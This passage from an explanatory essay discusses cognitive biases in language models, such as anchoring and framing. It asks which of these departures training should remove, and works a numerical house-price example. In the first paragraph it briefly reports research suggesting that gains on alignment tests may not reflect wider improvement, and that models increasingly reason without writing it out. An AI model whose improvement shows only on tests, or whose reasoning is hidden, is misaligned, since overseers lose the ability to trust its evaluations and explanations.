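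Other results from Anthropic are mixed. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working on its own, found ways to train models to do better on tests of ten kinds of failure without making them less capable. However, Kutasov and colleagues had shown that better scores on the target tests are unreliable evidence of wider improvement. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, a sensible written explanation will be weaker evidence that training has removed a bias.

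Kutasov and colleagues, like Lindsey, are concerned with character and conduct, not the axioms of choice. A model can refuse to blackmail anyone and still have circular preferences, so their findings bear on rational choice only by analogy. They suggest that a model might learn more from explanations of why a feminist bank teller must be a bank teller than from thousands of correct answers about Linda. This would be easy to test using held-out medical cases like those that misled the physicians.

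### Departures worth keeping

Removing every departure would do harm if training also taught models to ignore useful context. Suppose a model's own estimates of house prices have a mean squared error of 100. An honest asking price has an error of 400, unrelated to the model's, so the best mixture gives it a weight of 20%:

0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80.

If the number is random and has an error of 2,500, the same mixture does much worse:

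0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 2,500 = 164.

Giving every number this weight gives better estimates than ignoring them all only if more than about 76% of the numbers are informative. Training the model entirely on random anchors would make it look unbiased in a psychologist's test but make it worse at valuing houses.

Some gaps in a model's preferences are also worth keeping. A user undecided between teaching and medicine may want help thinking it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an assistant with complete preferences would steer people towards whichever outcome it ranked higher before they had formed their own view. An assistant may also need different priorities for editing a novel than for checking a prescription, much as a person has different duties as a parent and as an employee.

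Answers that depend on which option came first, or on whether the same sum appears as a gain or a loss, have no such defence. Developers could reward a model for giving the same answer when only these details change, and for changing its answer when they add real information. In the house-price example, a model that learned to tell informative numbers from random ones would have an error of 80 on the first kind and 100 on the second, which is better than using any single rule for both.
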